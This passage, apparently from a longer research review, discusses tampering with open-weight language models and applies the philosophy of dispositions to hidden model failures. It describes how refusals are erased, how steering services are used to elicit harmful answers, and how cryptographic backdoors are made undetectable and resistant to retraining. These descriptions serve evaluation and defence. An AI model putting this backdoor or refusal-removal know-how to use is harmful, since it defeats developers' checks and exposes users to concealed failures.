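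Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage. Needing 10,000 steps is not a very large obstacle either, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good training data than to pay for the computing. The dataset and tests they used, which cover relatively harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

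They also doubt that filtering works for general tendencies such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. Specific scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, but a model can learn to be abusive from text almost anywhere in its training data. Past attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. Filtering could therefore make a model that never refuses less useful for building a weapon while doing little to stop it from writing scams.

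### Deciding whether to release the weights

Because refusals are so easy to remove, the rate at which a model refuses harmful prompts is a poor guide to the risk of publishing its weights. A better test is what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight gpt-oss models and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

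This is still unusual. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no other developer of a frontier open-weight model was known to have reported such tests before release. The paper recommends testing models under steering, weight editing and other kinds of tampering as well as fine-tuning.

Evaluators also lack a common standard, so a developer can make a defence look strong by testing it against weak attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models within one framework. But a developer can't recall released weights if someone later discovers a better attack.

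### Hosted models

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user's access, and its users can't erase a refusal direction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could also take advantage of the weakness in data filtering by training a model without certain dangerous knowledge, then letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains the material.

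Providers can give up some of this protection by offering steering as a feature. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service that let customers adjust named features of Llama-3.1-8B without needing the weights. Turning up "brand identity" with the service's default settings made the model answer harmful requests. A provider that steers its own model to make it more helpful could also weaken its refusals for every customer. If the weights leak, whoever obtains them can make any of the edits described here, and the provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply to that copy.

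## Can a model be disposed to fail in a way no input triggers?

Erasing the refusal direction from a downloaded model produces harmful answers, but it also alters the model, and it is less clear whether the original was already inclined to give them. Philosophers call such an inclination a disposition. A glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. A model that fails only when someone edits it could already have the disposition to fail, as the glass does, or the edit could create that disposition, as replacing the steel in a cup with glass would make the cup fragile.

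### Wires, glasses and styrofoam

The simplest account of dispositions, known as the simple conditional analysis, is

x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C occurred

On this account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Ryle, Goodman and Quine accepted the account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). For a language model, C could be a prompt and M a harmful answer.

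In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving an electrical wire. A live wire is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but it would not conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly counts it as dead. If the device instead makes a dead wire live when touched, the analysis wrongly counts the dead wire as live. Martin's device is a "fink", and a disposition that vanishes when someone tests it is finkish.

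A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, although the glass is unchanged. *Teleological Dispositions* repeats Alexander Bird's example of a poison whose victim takes an antidote in time.

An object can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and someone nearby hates the noise so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

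Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, tries to repair the analysis. When a glass breaks, the blow causes it together with some property of the glass, such as its molecular structure, which he calls the causal basis of its fragility. On his account, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. This works for the live wire, which would conduct if it stayed live, but not for the packed glass, which keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, offers a further repair for masks, but Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judges that no conditional account handles every counterexample satisfactorily.

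Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing the circumstances more exactly. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. This conflicts with a principle Lewis relies on, that exact duplicates have the same dispositions whatever surrounds them, because an unpacked duplicate of the glass is certainly disposed to break when struck. Lewis is not entirely consistent about this, since he treats masks in much the same way as Choi and Gundersen do.

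### Does refusal remove the disposition or mask it?

Refusal training mostly resembles a mask. When Arditi and colleagues erased one direction from a model's activations, the model gave harmful answers that it must already have been able to write. A fink would instead remove that ability when the request arrived. For example, if a chatbot service switched to a less knowledgeable model whenever a request looked dangerous, the service as a whole would lose its ability to give a dangerous answer when someone asked for one.

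But refusal is part of the model, unlike packing material, which is separate from the glass. A content filter on the provider's servers is a better match for the packing, because a copy of the weights without the filter is an exact duplicate of the model behind it. By Lewis's principle, the two have the same dispositions. Every exact copy also refuses, though, so the principle gives us no reason to ignore refusal when we describe the model.

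Choi and Gundersen's approach is more useful here. The model is disposed to refuse when someone asks for help with a crime, and disposed to help with the same request when the refusal direction is missing. Erasing the direction tests the second claim directly and does not contradict the first.

Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may cause a failure one time and not another. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* uses the word "minkish" for dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them when the stimulus occurs. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 3% of the time, it isn't true that the model would fail if someone sent the prompt, so an analysis that allows only "would" or "would not" misses the disposition. But if 100 people send the prompt, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets the harmful answer.

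### A trigger that is only rare

Suppose a model checks whether its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a stored number, N. If it finds them, one activation, the match activation, rises from 0 to 10, and the later layers produce a harmful answer. Otherwise the match activation stays at 0 and the model behaves well.

If N is 10,403, the trigger is any text that contains both 101 and 103. Testers could easily miss such a text, but it is an ordinary possible input, so the model is disposed to fail under both the simple analysis and Lewis's repaired version.

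Kaneko (2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*) tested how much harder a rare trigger is to work out as it becomes more complicated. He trained language models to give a fixed reply only when every string in a secret set appeared in the input. He then used a program called Piccolo to search the model for likely trigger strings, and trained a second model to recognise the trigger using the first model's responses to those strings. With one or two strings in the secret set, training the second model took no more examples than training on correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took about three times as many. With ten, most runs had not reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples.

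### A trigger that nobody can compute

Now let N be RSA-2048, as in Christiano's example. The model is as disposed to fail as before, although testers can't produce the factors.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier for a client can build this kind of backdoor into it. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

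The company can use a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces a signature for any message and a public key checks whether a signature is valid. The backdoored model treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. It runs the check alongside the normal classifier, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor decides the output. The company has the secret key, so it can turn any application into a trigger.

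Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Under that assumption, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if the bank has the complete network. Seeing some of the company's triggers doesn't help the bank make new ones.

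Gradients don't help because the check only accepts or rejects. A signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random string does, so a search gets no sign that it is close. The proof also rules out any other efficient search, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature. A failed search is therefore no evidence that the trigger doesn't exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems and don't test latent-space attacks, but such an attack could work on their construction because they don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. An analyst who found the check could switch its result from "invalid" to "valid" and see the failure without having a signature. Jermyn wanted his Surgeon to do this. Here, editing activations could reveal a real danger that no feasible search over inputs would find.

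The second construction is much harder to attack this way. It applies to certain networks that have one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. The company trains the network exactly as instructed but secretly chooses the random numbers. If some lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one built honestly, even with access to all the weights and training data.

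This theorem covers practical latent-space searches. If such a search found failures noticeably more often in backdoored networks than in honest ones, it would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The backdoor's trigger reverses the sign of every hidden activation, which reverses the network's decision. A tester could reverse the signs directly, but that would also reverse an honest network's decision, so the search would struggle to tell the two apart.

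Retraining may not remove a planted backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient with respect to every weight is zero. Ordinary gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, whatever the client trains it to do. The theorem covers a network whose activations aren't perturbed as it runs, so it doesn't settle whether latent adversarial training, which perturbs them, would have an effect.

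In one proposed defence, the client runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This cancels any trigger that is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

These constructions are for classifiers. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to transformers by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights. He says they claim "unelicitability" against a defender with full access to the model.

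Kaneko also proves that nobody can install such a lock just by adding labelled examples to the training data. If the examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn to identify the triggers too.

He tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models followed this rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side did better than guessing on new lists, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

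The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help a developer who has never seen one. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights themselves.

### A state that no text produces

Finally, let N be 10,399, which is prime. The model runs the same check, and its later layers would respond to the match activation in the same way. But no two whole numbers greater than 1 have a product of 10,399, so the match activation stays at 0 for every prompt unless someone edits it. No prompt exactly reproduces the steered states in Mishra and colleagues' theorems either, although one might come close.

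The simple analysis can't distinguish this model from a harmless one. On the standard theory of conditionals, any statement of the form "if C happened, M would happen" is automatically true when C is impossible. On this analysis, then, the model is disposed to fail if someone gives it the factors of 10,399, but so are a harmless model without the check and a pocket calculator. All three are also disposed to behave perfectly in the same circumstances.

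Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argued in 2012 that some objects have dispositions whose stimulus is impossible. Vetter describes several of their examples in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*. Jane is disposed to be surprised if there is a detectable round square in front of her. Heidi, a mathematician, is disposed to produce a proof of a conjecture if there is one, but the conjecture is false, which nobody has discovered. A computer can similarly be disposed to display a mathematical result if it is true. On this view, the model that looks for factors of 10,399 has a disposition that the harmless model lacks, and a programmer who read the code would probably agree.

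Vetter argues that there are no such dispositions. Jane's case may be easy to explain away, since she could be reacting to her belief that she sees a round square. The cases of Heidi and the computer are harder to explain away, because a conjecture can be proved only if it is true, whatever anyone believes.

Vetter therefore gives a general argument based on names. If a key is disposed to open a door called Dora, and the door is also called Doris, then the key is disposed to open Doris. The disposition depends on the door and not on what we call it. Vetter applies this to Hari, an astronomer with no talent for logic. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus, so they can't be different planets. If impossible dispositions exist, Hari is presumably disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" would mean he is also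 disposed to make a great discovery if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus, which seems false. Since changing a name shouldn't change a disposition, Vetter concludes that Hari doesn't have the first disposition either.

According to Vetter, the intuitions in favour of impossible dispositions are equally strong whether or not the disposition involves a named object. Vetter therefore finds it ad hoc to reply that the argument covers only dispositions involving named objects and so leaves out a round square, which has no name.

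We can avoid the dispute by choosing an activation as the stimulus instead of a text. The model is disposed to fail when its match activation is at 10. No text sets the activation to 10, but an edit can, so the stimulus is possible. The claim is also informative, because it is false of the harmless model, which has no match activation. Jenkins, Nolan and Vetter could all accept this claim. They would still disagree about whether the model is also disposed to fail when given a text that can't exist.

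The disposition matters in practice even if no text triggers it. If further training changed the stored number from 10,399 to 10,403, any text containing 101 and 103 would trigger the failure. The harmless model would need to learn the entire mechanism to fail the same way.

### A failure that the edit supplies

Suppose the harmless model fails after someone rewrites its weights to include the check and the harmful response. The rewrite is like the device that makes a dead wire live. Only the altered model is disposed to fail, and the original was at most disposed to acquire that disposition.

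An attacker could instead leave the weights alone and push the last layer's activations towards harmful words. The model then resembles the styrofoam dish, because the harmful answer comes from the attacker's interference. Lewis does not count the dish as fragile, because a fragile object must break through a direct and standard process, and an angry neighbour tearing it apart is not such a process.

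The table shows whether each analysis counts the model, as it was before any edit, as disposed to fail under each stimulus.

| Model | Stimulus | Simple analysis | Lewis's repaired analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10,403 | Text containing 101 and 103 | Yes | Yes |
| N = RSA-2048 | Text containing the factors | Yes | Yes |
| N = 10,399 | Text containing the factors | Yes, as for every model | Yes, as for every model |
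| N = 10,399 | Match activation set to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| No check | Weights rewritten to add one | Yes | No |
| No check | Last layer pushed towards harmful words | Yes | No, if the failure must come about in a standard way |

### When "would fail if edited" is true of everything

The "yes" answers for the simple analysis in the last two rows raise a serious objection. A large enough edit can make any network do anything, as with Jermyn's unlimited Surgeon, so failing under some edit doesn't distinguish one model from another.

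Jiang and Haghtalab prove that made-up input vectors can produce any output, whatever continuous function is placed inside a common type of transformer layer. The proof therefore applies even to an untrained network with random weights. If being disposed to fail only meant failing on some sequence of vectors, such a network would be disposed to give bomb-making instructions.

One remedy is to limit the size of the edit. We could then compare models, since a model that fails after a small edit seems more disposed to fail than one that needs a large edit. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that an account of dispositions should allow for such comparisons, because we say that one glass is more fragile than another. But the size of an edit partly depends on arbitrary choices. If we double an activation everywhere and halve the weights applied to it, the network computes the same outputs, but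 an edit must be twice as large to have the same effect. A limit of 15 would allow us to raise the match activation from 0 to 10 in the first version but not from 0 to 20 in the second.

Another remedy is to allow only natural states. If "natural" means that some text produces the state, then by definition no model can be disposed to fail without an input that triggers the failure. If it means only that the state resembles recorded ones, this restriction can exclude real failures, such as the RSA-2048 model's.

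A more promising criterion is that the failure must come from a mechanism the model already has. Raising the match activation makes the 10,399 model fail because its later layers already contain a response to that activation. Testers can check this by disabling the response and raising the activation again, or by comparing the model with a clean one, as in tests for backdoors.

Even if a model already has a mechanism for failing, an edit may cause the failure through a different one. Lewis describes a glass that would lose one basis for its fragility when struck and immediately gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Similarly, an edit could disable one route to a harmful answer and open another, hidden one. The tester would be right that the model is disposed to fail, but wrong to count this failure as an example of that disposition.

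The amount of information in the edit, compared with the output, also matters. If changing one activation from 0 to 10 makes a model write 500 words of accurate instructions, nearly all the content must come from the model. An edit that sets thousands of numbers to produce one particular answer could contain much of that answer, as Fort's edits did when they made the model output random strings. This comparison is less useful for failures that need little content, such as agreeing to a harmful request.

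The 10,399 model passes these tests because its failure comes from its own mechanism and a very simple edit brings it out. A model can therefore be disposed to fail in a way that no input triggers. Most failures under steering are harder to classify because nobody has identified their mechanisms as clearly.

### Capabilities and mechanisms

Developers usually ask what a model can do, a question that raises many of the same problems. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin point out that testing for capabilities has become a major part of the field, but researchers have not examined what having a capability means.

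One answer is conditional: a model has a capability if it would succeed at the task under suitable conditions. The evaluator must then decide which conditions are suitable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous biology, and some of them quickly relearned most of it. Such a model lacks the capability if the conditions include only ordinary prompts, but has it if they include brief retraining. If they include unlimited training on scientific papers, almost every model has the capability, and the objection about large edits applies again.

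The alternative is to look inside the model and say it has a capability if it contains the parts needed to perform the task, just as a glass is fragile because of its structure. Recovery after retraining is then evidence of the capability if the retraining was brief, but not if it was unlimited, because unlimited retraining could have supplied all the parts.

These approaches overlap. Lewis uses a conditional to define a causal basis, as a property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. Researchers also identify a mechanism largely by changing it and seeing what happens, so someone who looks for mechanisms still has to decide which changes are fair tests.

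The approaches differ most over capabilities that nothing could bring out. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Spencer (2016) argues in *Able to Do the Impossible* that someone can be able to do something that is metaphysically impossible for them to do, and Nguyen disputes this in *Unable to Do the Impossible*. If Spencer is right, a model doesn't necessarily lack a capability just because no prompt could ever draw out its knowledge.

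A mechanism can also exist without anyone being able to identify it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, if someone secretly chooses the random numbers, the weights contain a working backdoor that no efficient inspection can distinguish from ordinary randomness. An account based on mechanisms would correctly count that network as disposed to fail, but an evaluator could not apply the account in practice.
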